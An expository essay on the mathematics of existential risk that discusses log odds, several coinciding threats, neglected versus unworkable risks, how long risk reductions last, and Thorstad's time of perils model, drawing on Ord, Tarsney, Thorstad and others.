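Some people treat log odds as the thing to maximise, and not just as a description of how effort reduces risk. The best-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. According to the summary of his views in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he thinks humanity is very likely doomed, because making advanced AI share human aims is extremely hard and nobody has a workable plan, and that people should try to maximise the log odds of survival. The post questions only the attitude he recommends, "dying with dignity", on the grounds that it is demotivating.

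A deeper problem with maximising average log odds is that it can favour a lower chance of survival. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving. Another gives either a 1% or a 30% chance, depending on a fact nobody yet knows, and the two are equally likely. The second plan's overall chance of success is 15.5%, but the average of its two log odds corresponds to a probability of only about 6%. Somebody who maximises average log odds would therefore choose the first plan and accept a greater risk of extinction. They might also refuse to learn the missing fact, even if doing so took no effort, because the second plan's log odds are those of 15.5% before anyone learns it, and learning it would lower them on average.

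Log odds are easier to defend as a rule of thumb for people who expect others to contribute. If the chance of survival is 1%, a project that doubles it adds only one percentage point. But if five other projects will each double it too, the project makes the difference between 32% and 64%. Log odds make the project look valuable from the start, while percentage points make it look trivial until the other projects are taken into account. Influence still depends on percentage points, because it equals *d* × *S* and *d* is a difference between two probabilities.

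### When several threats coincide

The value of one project can depend on others for a similar reason when humanity faces more than one threat. Surviving a period means surviving everything in it. If the threats are independent, the probability of doing so is the product of the chances of surviving each one. Write *r*ⱼ for the risk from threat *j* alone. Removing that threat adds

*r*ⱼ × (the chance of surviving all the others).

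Suppose there are two independent threats and somebody removes one that carries a 50% risk. If the other also carries a 50% risk, the chance of survival rises from 25% to 50%, a gain of 25 points. If the other carries a 90% risk, the chance of survival rises from 5% to 10%, a gain of 5 points. Removing the same threat does a fifth as much good in the more dangerous period, because the other threat would probably kill everybody anyway.

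The total risk does not show how much removing one threat would reduce it. One threat of 75% produces the same total risk, 75%, as two independent threats of 50%. Removing the single threat reduces the total by 75 percentage points, while removing one of the two reduces it by 25.

Experimental evidence suggests that people find this kind of problem hard. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, told participants how likely each of three independent disasters was, and how far spending a whole $100 million budget on it would lower that probability (its "addressability"). Participants had to divide the budget to minimise the chance that any of the disasters would happen. In the first experiment, the 783 people who finished it and passed an attention check spread the money too evenly. They gave addressability about four fifths of the weight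 it should have had, and the baseline chance of survival only about a quarter.

The severity of a threat affects which threat to work on within a period, but it does not make a more dangerous period a better place to spend money. Among equally addressable threats, the most dangerous should take priority. In Elga and colleagues' example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the overall chance of survival becomes 3.6% rather than 3.2%. The first threat takes priority because the second is milder. Reducing the risk from the first by one percentage point adds 0.4 points to the overall chance of survival, and would do so however dangerous the first threat was. Reducing the risk from the second by one point adds only 0.04, because the first would probably wipe out humanity.

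This matters more when the threats are larger. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that people can simply add up the reductions when risks are 10% or less. Elga agreed that the difference is modest in that case, and noted that Ord makes the same point about very small risks in an appendix to *The Precipice*. If the chances of surviving two threats are 90% and 99%, a small cut in the larger risk is worth 10% more than an equal cut in the smaller. If the chances are 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more.

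Ord's estimates are mostly low enough that eliminating a risk would raise the chance of survival by nearly the size of that risk. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he put the risk from AI this century at 10%, the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30, and the total at one in six. If the threats are independent, eliminating the pandemic risk would add about 2.9 percentage points to the chance of survival instead of 3.3, and eliminating the AI risk would add 9.3 instead of 10. If the total risk is 80% or 90%, coinciding threats weaken the case for action much more.

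Independence is itself an assumption, and according to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks. He recommends testing conclusions by treating the risks first as independent, then as fully correlated, then as fully anti-correlated. If two threats of 50% each are fully correlated, they occur in the same possible futures, so the total risk is 50% and removing one threat does not reduce it. If they are fully anti-correlated, every possible future contains exactly one of them, so the total risk is 100% and removing one reduces it by 50 percentage points. If they are independent, removing one reduces the total risk by 25 points. Positive correlation therefore makes it less useful to remove a single threat and more useful to deal with a shared cause, such as hostility between great powers.

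### Neglected or unworkable

Readers of Ord have attributed to him a more direct argument that a high risk is also highly reducible. If the risk is high, people have probably neglected it, so the cheap and effective measures are still available and a little extra work should reduce the risk a lot.

Engineered pandemics may be an example of a serious but neglected risk. Wiblin and colleagues report that the Biological Weapons Convention, the international treaty against these weapons, had only four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. If Ord is roughly right about engineered pandemics, that is very little effort for such a serious danger. The impatience that Growiec and Prettner describe is one reason people might continue to neglect a danger after recognising it.

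A risk may be high because nothing works against it, rather than because people have neglected it. Almost everybody wants to survive, so if a danger were easy to remove, they might have removed it already. The argument that extra effort achieves more against a neglected risk also depends on two conditions. First, returns have to diminish, so that the earliest efforts achieve the most. Those efforts may achieve nothing if a treaty is useless until every major power has joined, or if a research field produces no results until it reaches a certain size. Second, the person has to be able to supply the resource that is lacking. Extra researchers will not help much if the shortage is of political support.

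A small model shows why the level of risk cannot settle which explanation is right. Let *R* be the resources that people have spent on a threat, and let *H* be its hardness, the amount that would bring the risk down to 50%. Suppose that

*r* = *H*/(*H* + *R*).

The odds of catastrophe are then *H*/*R*, so each doubling of spending halves them, which is a fixed shift in log odds. In an invented example, two threats each carry a 20% risk. The first has a hardness of $25 million, and people have spent $100 million on it. The second has a hardness of $2.5 billion, and people have spent $10 billion on it. Another $10 million would reduce the first risk by about 1.5 percentage points and the second by about 0.016, a more than ninetyfold difference.

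In this model, an extra unit of resources reduces the risk by *d* = *r*(1 − *r*)/*R*, which equals *r*²/*H*. If people have spent equal amounts on two threats, any difference in risk comes from hardness, and the first expression shows that leverage peaks at 50% risk. If greater hardness raises the risk from 80% to 98%, *d* falls by a factor of eight. If the threats are equally hard, any difference in risk comes from neglect, and the second expression shows that leverage keeps rising as risk increases. If lower spending raises the risk from 20% to 80%, *d* becomes 16 times as large. High risk can therefore imply either low or high leverage, depending on whether it comes from hardness or neglect.

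*A critique of The Precipice* quotes Ord's "Principle of Proportionality", which recommends that when risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should spend on each in proportion to its contribution to the total. The critique objects that the principle rests on a conjecture that Cotton-Barratt stated without proof. But the principle does follow if the risks are small enough to add up and the fraction of each risk that people remove grows at the same rate with the logarithm of spending on it. An extra dollar then removes an amount proportional to *r*/*R*, where *r* is the size of the risk and *R* is the spending on it, and the total reduction is greatest when that ratio is the same for every risk. A world that followed the principle would therefore get no more from an extra dollar spent on a 10% risk than from one spent on a 1% risk. The larger risk offers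 better returns only if it receives less than its proportional share of spending.

The same critique objects that Ord hardly tries to estimate tractability, even though it seems to differ greatly between some risks. Scientists understand biological threats fairly well, and the main obstacles are in engineering and policy. Nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold, which the critique takes as a reason to give more weight to the possibility that the problem is very hard. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that such differences are limited. If one problem is 300 times as large as another, it argues, saying that the larger one is also 100 times less tractable is a very strong claim. It allows exceptions where returns are far from logarithmic or where there is no feasible plan of attack. When a risk is high, people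 disagree about whether these exceptions apply, so the limit helps less than it does with ordinary problems.

It also matters whether an estimate of risk already accounts for future efforts to reduce it. Ord says his figures allow for the substantial efforts he expects people to make. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and he thinks people will remove one before it is time to pull the trigger. He therefore expects these efforts to roughly halve the risk, to one in six. A high estimate of this kind supports the neglect argument less than one that assumes nobody will act, because the forecast may already include the easiest measures.

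The first way to tell a neglected risk from an unworkable one is to look at what people have tried. A risk that remains high after decades of varied and well-funded work suggests that it is unworkable, while a high risk that hardly anyone has worked on could be either. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone searching for a solution without knowing how hard the problem is, so a failure could mean either a bad idea or a hard problem. Suppose people initially think a risk is equally likely to be neglected or unworkable. Each new approach has a 30% chance of success if the risk is merely neglected and a 1% chance if it is unworkable. After five independent approaches have failed, the probability that the risk is merely neglected drops from 50% to 15%. If all five were versions of one idea, bound to succeed or fail together, it drops only to 41%.

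Other evidence can be gathered without attempting the whole problem. Engineers can calculate how much energy it would take to deflect an asteroid of a given size and compare it with what rockets can deliver. Health agencies can test whether a system for detecting new diseases catches ordinary outbreaks early. The result is evidence about the second stage of Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's model, even though no outbreak has come close to causing extinction. Low spending is more encouraging if funders have never examined the available proposals than if experts have examined them and given up.

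Such evidence can be worth buying before spending on the risk itself. Suppose a donor with $10 million thinks there is a 10% chance that a 20% risk is like the first threat in the model and a 90% chance that it is like the second. The expected reduction is about 0.16 percentage points, ten times what it would be if the risk were certainly like the second. If another project would reliably remove 0.5 points for the same money, the donor should prefer that project. But if a pilot study could show which kind of risk it was, the donor could fund work on the risk if it was neglected and the other project if not, for an expected reduction of about 0.6 points. The study would be worth up to about $1.6 million of the budget, even though it would probably show that the money should go to the other project.

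## How long the benefit of reducing risk lasts

If an effort to reduce this century's risk succeeds, humanity survives until a later catastrophe, so how long it survives depends on later risk. The effort may also produce a treaty or technology that keeps lowering risk in later centuries, and how long that effect lasts depends on the treaty or technology. Both durations affect how much good the effort does.

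Suppose efforts this century save humanity in 1,000 possible futures. If later risk is 20% per century, people are still alive in 800 of those futures after one century, in 512 after three, and in 107 after ten. If later risk is *r*′ per century, the share of those futures in which people are still alive after *n* centuries is (1 − *r*′)ⁿ, which falls to half after ln 2 / −ln(1 − *r*′) centuries. That is about 3 centuries if later risk is 20%, 34 if it is 2%, and 690 if it is 0.1%.

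### Events that cancel the effect

Even without later catastrophes, the benefit of reducing risk may not last. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney considers actions meant to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Such an action has lasting value only if the better state would persist and the worse state would have persisted without the action. He calls the second condition "complement persistence". Extinction meets this condition well because extinct species do not come back, but another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and build its own civilisation.

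Tarsney calls anything that could cancel the effect an "exogenous nullifying event". A negative event, such as a later war that kills everybody, destroys the civilisation that the action saved. A positive event creates a civilisation where there would otherwise have been none. "Exogenous" means that the chance of the event does not depend on the action, so the war counts even though people start it.

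If these events arrive at a constant yearly rate λ, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). The expected value of the action is then

*d* × ∫ *v*(*t*) e^(−λ*t*) d*t*,

where *v*(*t*) is the value of civilisation in year *t* and *d* is the rise in the probability that humanity survives until the model starts counting, in the year 3022. If *v*(*t*) is constant and the future is long, the integral is close to *v*/λ. This is the *v*/*r*′ of the Simple Model again, counted in years and with replacement civilisations included.

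Tarsney uses the formula to compare two ways of spending $1 million. The money would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life if spent on public health in poor countries, or raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion if spent on reducing existential risk. He deliberately chose a very low figure for the chance of survival, assuming that humanity could raise it by only one percentage point if everybody worked on nothing else for a thousand years, and that $1 million buys a proportional share of that work.

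In one version of the model, people stay on Earth and produce 6 billion years of healthy life each year. In the other, they also spread to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million people. The table shows how many times as much good the money does if it is spent on existential risk rather than public health.

| Yearly rate of nullifying events | People stay on Earth | People settle other stars |
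|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If people stay on Earth, spending on existential risk does more good only when the rate is below about 1.2 in 100 million per year. If they settle other stars, the rate only has to be below about 1.35 in 10,000 per year (1.3% per century). Settlement also makes the value far more sensitive to the rate. When the rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the benefit lasts ten times as long and civilisation grows about a thousand times larger in that time, so the value rises 10,000-fold. Even then, 99% of the value comes within about a million years. Tarsney takes this as some reason for longtermists to think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions.

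Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that settlers would stay on each new planet for some time before moving on. If they took 1,000 years to fill one planet before travelling five light years to the next, they would spread at 0.5% of the speed of light. The rate of nullifying events would then have to be below about 1.45 in 100,000 per year, or 0.145% per century.

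These thresholds also depend on reducibility. Tarsney mentions Benjamin Todd's much more optimistic estimate that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. At that price, $1 million lowers the risk by 0.00001 percentage points. Even if risk is 20% in every century and people never leave Earth, survival gives an expected five centuries, or 3 trillion years of healthy life. The $1 million therefore buys 300,000 of those years, 30 times what it buys in public health. Risk reduction can be a good use of money even when persistence is low, if the risk is cheap enough to reduce.

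Tarsney doesn't settle on a rate. He suggests assigning a probability of at least one in 1,000 to people settling the stars and, if they do, at least one in 1,000 to the rate being one in a million per year or lower. These probabilities alone make spending on existential risk at least 47 times as valuable as spending on public health, even with his very low figure for *d*. But nearly all of that value comes from a scenario with a one in a million probability, and the $1 million is extremely unlikely to make any difference even in that scenario. Tarsney worries that relying on such small probabilities is fanatical, and he leaves open whether people should do so.

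Uncertainty about the rate also makes the benefit fade more slowly as time passes. Suppose again that there is a 90% chance that later risk is 20% per century and a 10% chance that it is 0.1%. The average risk is 18% at first. If humanity survives ten centuries, the two possibilities become about equally likely, and the average falls to 10%. If it survives twenty, the average falls to 2%, because humanity would probably have died out by then if the risk were 20%. Preventing extinction now would therefore probably gain humanity only a few centuries, but there is about a 10% chance that it would gain far more.

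### Reductions that outlast the century

In Tarsney's model, the action cannot change the rate. *High risk, low reward* also considers actions that lower the risk in later centuries, while keeping the Simple Model's other assumptions.

In that model, making one century completely safe is worth *v*, so *High risk, low reward* values removing all risk for *N* centuries at *N* × *v*. An institution that kept everyone completely safe for 300 years would be worth 3*v*, the value of three centuries, whatever the level of risk.

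Now suppose people cut the risk by a fraction *f* in every century for ever. The future was worth *v*(1/*r* − 1) and is now worth *v*(1/[(1 − *f*)*r*] − 1). The difference is

(*f*/(1 − *f*)) × (*v*/*r*).

If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut lowers it to 18%. This lengthens the expected future from 4 centuries to about 4.6, a gain of five-ninths of a century. A permanent 90% cut lowers the risk to 2% and adds 45 centuries. Thorstad considers this modest compared with the astronomical values longtermists often have in mind, though it is 50 times the value of the same cut lasting only one century. Removing all the risk permanently would have infinite value, but he knows of no proposal that could do it.

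The same method works for a cut that lasts *N* centuries and then ends. Its value is that of a permanent cut multiplied by

1 − [1 − (1 − *f*)*r*]ᴺ,

which is the chance that humanity dies out while the cut is still in force. A measure that outlasts humanity is as good as a permanent one. The results for a 10% cut are:

| Risk per century | Lasts 1 century | Lasts 10 centuries | Lasts 100 centuries | Permanent |
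|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1*v* | 0.48*v* | 0.56*v* | 0.56*v* |
| 2% | 0.1*v* | 0.92*v* | 4.7*v* | 5.6*v* |
| 0.1% | 0.1*v* | 1.0*v* | 9.6*v* | 111*v* |

A reduction in risk that lasts one century is worth the same at every level of risk. The longer the reduction lasts, the more a high level of risk lowers its value. If the risk is 20% per century, a measure that lasts ten centuries has 86% of the value of a permanent one, because humanity will probably not survive much longer than that. The figure is less than 1% if the risk is 0.1% per century.

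Most real measures last for years or decades, so the yearly Rethink Priorities model is useful for assessing them. In one example, Muñoz Morán assumes that risk is 0.22% a year for a century, or about 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for the first five years is then worth 28.6 years of the present world. This agrees with *d* × *S*, because the action removes about 0.56 percentage points of risk and the future is worth a little over 5,000 years of the present world.

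He then calculates the value of a much smaller reduction, one ten-thousandth of the existing risk. The table gives his results in hours and days of the present world, assuming that each year of the future is worth the same. A day of the present world contains nearly 19 million years of healthy life.

| How long the reduction lasts | Constant risk, about 20% per century | One dangerous period, then low risk | Two dangerous periods with low risk between and after |
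|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 53 minutes | 16 hours | 13 hours |
| 5 years | 4 hours | 3 days | 3 days |
| 50 years | 2 days | 32 days | 26 days |
| 500 years | 11 days | 76 days | 62 days |
| 2,000 years | 16 days | 114 days | 139 days |

Making a risk reduction last longer adds the most value when it would otherwise be short. Under constant risk, extending it from 5 years to 50 raises its value nearly tenfold, but extending it from 500 to 2,000 raises its value by only about half, because humanity may well be gone before the later years arrive. If there is one dangerous period, the gains from extending the reduction slow down because little risk remains once the period is over. A second dangerous period makes a short reduction less valuable, since humanity may survive the first and die in the second, but it makes a 2,000-year reduction more valuable, since the same measure helps in both.

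### What could last that long

Muñoz Morán suspects that reductions in existential risk rarely last more than 50 years. Some actions reduce risk a lot for a short time or a little for a long time, but few reduce it a lot for a long time. A law restricting the computing power available for AI might last only until the next government repeals it, and new technology can make a safeguard obsolete.

Someone else might also have taken the same action later. Suppose one person sets up a ten-year programme now, and another person would have set up an identical one in year 5 but no longer sees the need. The programme then provides protection in years 1 to 10 instead of years 5 to 14. The first person has brought the protection forward by four years, which is much less than adding ten years of protection. That could still be very valuable if the danger is greatest in the first few years.

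Physical defences might last longer. Muñoz Morán's example is a shield in space that protects Earth from asteroids for thousands of years. But a defence against one danger leaves the others in place. Suppose asteroids carry a 1 in 50,000 risk of extinction per century and a shield removes it for ever. The shield adds about 18 days to humanity's expected survival if the total risk is 20% per century, but about 20 centuries if the total is 0.1%. It adds more when the total risk is low because humanity is then likely to reach the centuries in which the shield is needed, and likely to survive for a long time after the shield has saved it.

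Settling other planets would protect people against some disasters on Earth, but mainly the less worrying ones. Tarsney notes that settlement would help with asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change, but much less, if at all, with engineered pathogens, nuclear war or hostile AI. He adds that hardly anyone a century ago could have imagined most of the dangers that worry people today. Any measure designed for present dangers may therefore remove a shrinking share of the total risk.

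Unlike a shield, institutions can adapt to new dangers. *High risk, low reward* accepts that people could found international bodies to prevent existential catastrophes and that these might last several centuries, but doubts that they or their successors would still exist in millions of years. Tarsney points out that some religions have preserved values for a very long time, and that a constitution might do the same if it were strong enough to resist bad rulers and flexible enough to cope with change. He thinks the main obstacle is that nobody knows which arrangements would last. Institutional reforms are also easier to undo than extinction, and easier for somebody else to achieve later, so he expects their effects to disappear sooner than those of preventing a catastrophe.

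An institution that lasts only a few centuries could still have a large effect if risk is high for those centuries and low afterwards, because it would be in place for nearly all the danger. If risk stays high forever, the same institution only delays extinction.

### Cumulative risk and risk per century

When people talk about "existential risk" without naming a period, they can easily lose sight of whether an action affects one century or many. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over several centuries. If each of *N* centuries carries the same risk *r*, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ.

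If existential risk is 20% per century, cumulative risk over ten centuries is 89%. To cut that by just one percentage point by acting on this century alone, people would have to lower this century's risk from 20% to about 12.5%. Over 100 centuries, a one-point cut would be impossible this way. Even making this century perfectly safe would cut cumulative risk by only about one in 20 billion, since humanity would almost certainly die out in one of the other 99.

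Thorstad finds this confusion in a well-known argument by Bostrom. Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, has an expected value of at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that the reduction must be in cumulative risk to give a 10⁻⁸ chance of saving the whole billion years.

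A billion years is ten million centuries. After a cut of 10⁻⁸ in cumulative risk, humanity must have at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving all of them, so (1 − *r*)^10,000,000 must be at least 10⁻⁸. If the risk *r* is the same in every century, it can be at most about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). That is about 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists give for this century. Even this small cut in cumulative risk therefore requires a very large cut in every century's risk, including centuries that people alive today can do little to affect.

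Thorstad concludes that reducing cumulative risk is a coordination problem between generations. If the target is an average risk of one in a million per century and the risk this century is 10%, the next 100,000 centuries would have to carry no risk to make up for it. Each generation would have to make sacrifices for later ones, and no generation can punish its successors for failing to do the same.

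Self-interest would motivate some of the reduction in risk. With eight billion people alive, a 20% risk of extinction in a century means 1.6 billion expected deaths among them, which gives even people who care nothing about later generations a strong reason to reduce it. At a risk of one in a million, the expected deaths fall to 8,000. People who care only about themselves and those around them would then have little reason to reduce the risk further, though doing so could greatly lengthen the expected future.

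Bostrom's defenders can reply that present people do not have to bring about the low risk in later centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and zero for the next billion years. Lowering this century's risk to 19.999999% then lowers cumulative risk by 10⁻⁸, and Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives is roughly right. Thorstad calls Bostrom's claim misleading but "not strictly speaking false". Even a 1% chance that later centuries will be that safe would make the reduction worth about a million lives in expectation.

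Thorstad also shows how the distinction affects an existing cost estimate. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, with a million years of future life at stake. Under one of their three estimates of the initial risk, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50. Thorstad takes the 1% reduction to apply in every future century, and recalculates the cost with other existential risks included.

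| | Total risk 20% per century | Total risk 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological risk 1% lower in every century** | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |
| **Biological risk 1% lower this century only** | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

For comparison, he estimates that the best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life. If the total risk is 1%, the biological programme costs less than that per year of life when its effects are permanent, and far more when they last one century. If the total risk is 20%, it costs more in both cases, and making the effects permanent lowers the cost only fivefold instead of a hundredfold.

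In the original estimate, Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiply the reduction in one century's risk by all the life-years in the following million years. This calculation would also fit a programme that reduces risk for only one century, if later risk is close to zero.

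## When high risk and high influence go together

High risk brings high influence when the danger is temporary, people can reduce it, and a long and good future follows. Sagan's time of perils fits this description, as does Ord's view in *The Precipice* (2020), which opens with a species close to destroying itself and an immensely promising future at stake. In an interview with Fitch about the book, Ord said he pictures humanity walking along a narrow ledge above a long drop. He believes this is the most dangerous period humanity will ever go through, and that surviving the next few centuries is the hardest step towards a future of a million years or more.

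It matters how many centuries "few" means, because a danger that lasts one century affects influence very differently from one that lasts fifty, even if the risk in each century is the same.

### The time of perils model

*High risk, low reward* adds a temporary danger to the Simple Model. Risk is *r* per century for *N* centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to *r*′. Every century is still worth *v*, and every catastrophe still causes extinction.

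Write *V*ₛ for the value of the future at the moment when the danger ends. From then on the Simple Model applies at the lower risk, so

*V*ₛ = *v*(1 − *r*′)/*r*′.

If later risk is 0.1%, this comes to 999 centuries. Humanity lives to see the danger end with probability (1 − *r*)ᴺ, and the whole future, including the dangerous centuries, is worth

[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] × *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* + (1 − *r*)ᴺ × *V*ₛ.

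Thorstad reads this as a weighted average of two worlds, one that stays at the dangerous level forever and one that is already safe. Suppose that *r* is 20% and *r*′ is 0.1%. If the danger lasts two centuries, the safe world has a weight of 64%, and the future is worth about 641 centuries. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the safe world has a weight of about 1 in 70,000, and the future is worth hardly more than the four centuries that humanity could expect under permanent danger.

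Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. As before, the good this does is *d* × *S*, and *d* is *f* × *r*. To find *S*, assume that humanity survives this century. It then gets *v* for this century, an expected *v*(1 − *r*) for the next, and so on to the end of the dangerous period. It also has *N* − 1 dangerous centuries left to survive before it reaches safety. Therefore

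*S* = *v*[1 + (1 − *r*) + … + (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹] + (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*V*ₛ.

The sum in square brackets equals [1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ]/*r*. Multiplying *S* by *f* × *r* gives Thorstad's result:

value of the cut = *fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*V*ₛ.

The part before the plus sign is the gain within the dangerous period, meaning the extra time people can expect to live through before the danger ends. It is always less than *fv*, the value of the same cut under permanent danger, so it never exceeds one century. The part after the plus sign is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. Thorstad calls it the "crucial factor" because it must provide nearly all the value whenever a cut is worth many centuries.

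The expression *r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ in the crucial factor is the probability that, if we rolled the dice for all *N* dangerous centuries in advance, disaster would come up this century and in none of the others. Only in those futures does saving humanity this century get it to safety. If disaster also comes up in a later dangerous century, saving humanity now only postpones its end.

Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%, for different lengths of the dangerous period and different levels of later risk:

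| Later risk | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| **0.1%** | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| **0.01%** | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and later risk is 0.01%, the cut in risk is worth 160 centuries. If the period lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth a tenth of a century at every level of later risk shown, the same as if the danger never ended. *High risk, low reward* concludes that the value can be astronomical only if the dangerous period is short and later risk is very low, and that even a 1% later risk makes astronomical value hard to reach.

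Thorstad illustrates the effect of length by comparing a dangerous weekend with a dangerous year. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the weekend, but can expect a long and happy life if they survive it, should go to great lengths to reduce the risk. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a whole year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to make the time they have as happy as possible. Making one day completely safe raises the chance of surviving the weekend from 64% to 80%, but raises the chance of surviving the year only from about 4 in 10³⁶ to about 5 in 10³⁶.

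The comparison assumes that people can act on only one day's risk. A person facing the dangerous year would look for a treatment that works every day, or for a way to end the danger early in the year. Whether humanity has options like these depends partly on what kind of danger it faces.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes a term much like the crucial factor. The paper compares continuing science with pausing it for a year when new discoveries may bring a dangerous period closer. In the baseline version, a pause does not change the chance of eventually leaving the dangerous period, so the value of what comes afterwards does not affect the comparison. If the danger includes extinction, an extra year of it may deprive humanity of that later future, so the returns to science depend crucially on how much that future is worth.

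Nobody knows how long the present danger will last. As with uncertainty about later risk, the expected value of a cut in risk comes from averaging the values in Thorstad's table, not the lengths. Suppose later risk will be 0.01%, and someone thinks the danger is equally likely to last 2 centuries or 50 centuries. A 10% cut is worth 160*v* if the danger lasts 2 centuries and 0.1*v* if it lasts 50, so its expected value is about 80*v*. Putting the average length of 26 centuries into the formula instead gives less than 1*v*.

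### The most influential level of risk

Under permanent danger, the value of a relative reduction does not depend on the level of risk. Under temporary danger it does, and a short calculation that Thorstad does not give shows how. The level of risk affects the crucial factor only through *r*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹. For two or more dangerous centuries, the slope of this expression with respect to *r* is

(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻²(1 − *Nr*),

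which is positive when *r* is below 1/*N* and negative when *r* is above it. The crucial factor is therefore largest when *r* = 1/*N*. Including the gain within the dangerous period moves the peak up very slightly, from 10% to 10.09% if the danger lasts for ten centuries and later risk is 0.1%.

The table gives the crucial factor for a 10% cut in this century's risk, with a later risk of 0.1%.

| Length of the dangerous period | *r* = 2% | *r* = 10% | *r* = 20% | *r* = 50% |
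|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2*v* | 10*v* | 20*v* | 50*v* |
| 2 centuries | 2*v* | 9*v* | 16*v* | 25*v* |
| 5 centuries | 1.8*v* | 6.6*v* | 8.2*v* | 3.1*v* |
| 10 centuries | 1.7*v* | 3.9*v* | 2.7*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.7*v* | 0.06*v* | 0.0004*v* | almost 0 |

If the danger lasts for ten centuries, raising the risk per century from 2% to 10% more than doubles the crucial factor. Raising the risk further to 20% reduces the factor by almost a third, and at 50% hardly anything is left. A higher risk means there is more risk to remove this century, but it also makes it more likely that one of the remaining dangerous centuries will kill everybody. Once the risk per century exceeds 1/*N* (10% in this example), the second effect outweighs the first.

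The exception is a danger that lasts for a single century. No dangerous centuries follow it, so the value of cutting the risk by a given fraction rises in proportion to the risk.

At Ord's estimate of a one in six risk per century, the turning point is a danger that lasts six centuries. A somewhat higher risk per century would make a relative reduction worth more if the danger lasts less than that, and worth less if it lasts longer. Ord's "next few centuries" is probably less than six, though not by a wide margin, so on his view higher risk would raise influence.

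All this assumes that effort removes a fixed fraction of the risk. If it instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, higher risk never raises influence. Removing one point at the start of a ten-century danger is worth 8.4*v* when the risk is 2% per century, 3.9*v* at 10%, 1.4*v* at 20% and 0.04*v* at 50%. If the danger lasts only one century, removing a point is worth 10*v* at every level of risk. If effort shifts the log odds by a fixed amount, influence peaks at a risk of 1/(*N* + 1) per century for a danger lasting *N* centuries, so even a single dangerous century is most influential at a risk of 50%.

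The peak exists because *r* applies to the whole dangerous period. If a crisis raises the risk in this century alone, the value of a relative reduction still rises in proportion to the risk.

Influence can even change while the level of risk stays the same. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for ten centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. Cutting the first century's risk by 10% is worth 2.8*v*. If humanity survives to the tenth century, the same cut in that century's risk is worth 20*v*, because humanity then has only one dangerous century left to survive. People in the tenth century therefore have about seven times as much influence as people in the first.

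### A single transition or a lasting state

The model measures risk per century, but not every risk builds up evenly over time. State risks accumulate for as long as a condition lasts, while a transition risk arises once, when people pass from one condition to another. Bostrom seems to have introduced the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that he used the term "step risks", while Ord prefers "transition risks".

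Asteroids are a state risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that if nobody can deflect them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, so there is some reason to deal with the risk as soon as possible. A transition risk begins only when the transition does, and does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. The entry suggests that advanced AI is perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, reports that he considered the state risks of life before advanced AI low compared with the risk of the transition to it.

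The entry also infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, because state risks tend to be natural and transition risks tend to come from human activity, which accounts for far more of the total. But human activity can also create state risks. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, and it created a risk of nuclear war that will last as long as the weapons exist.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, express the distinction mathematically. They start from the hazard rate δ, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at a given moment. Adding up δ over all future time gives a total, *X*, and the chance that humanity never suffers a catastrophe is

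e^(−*X*).

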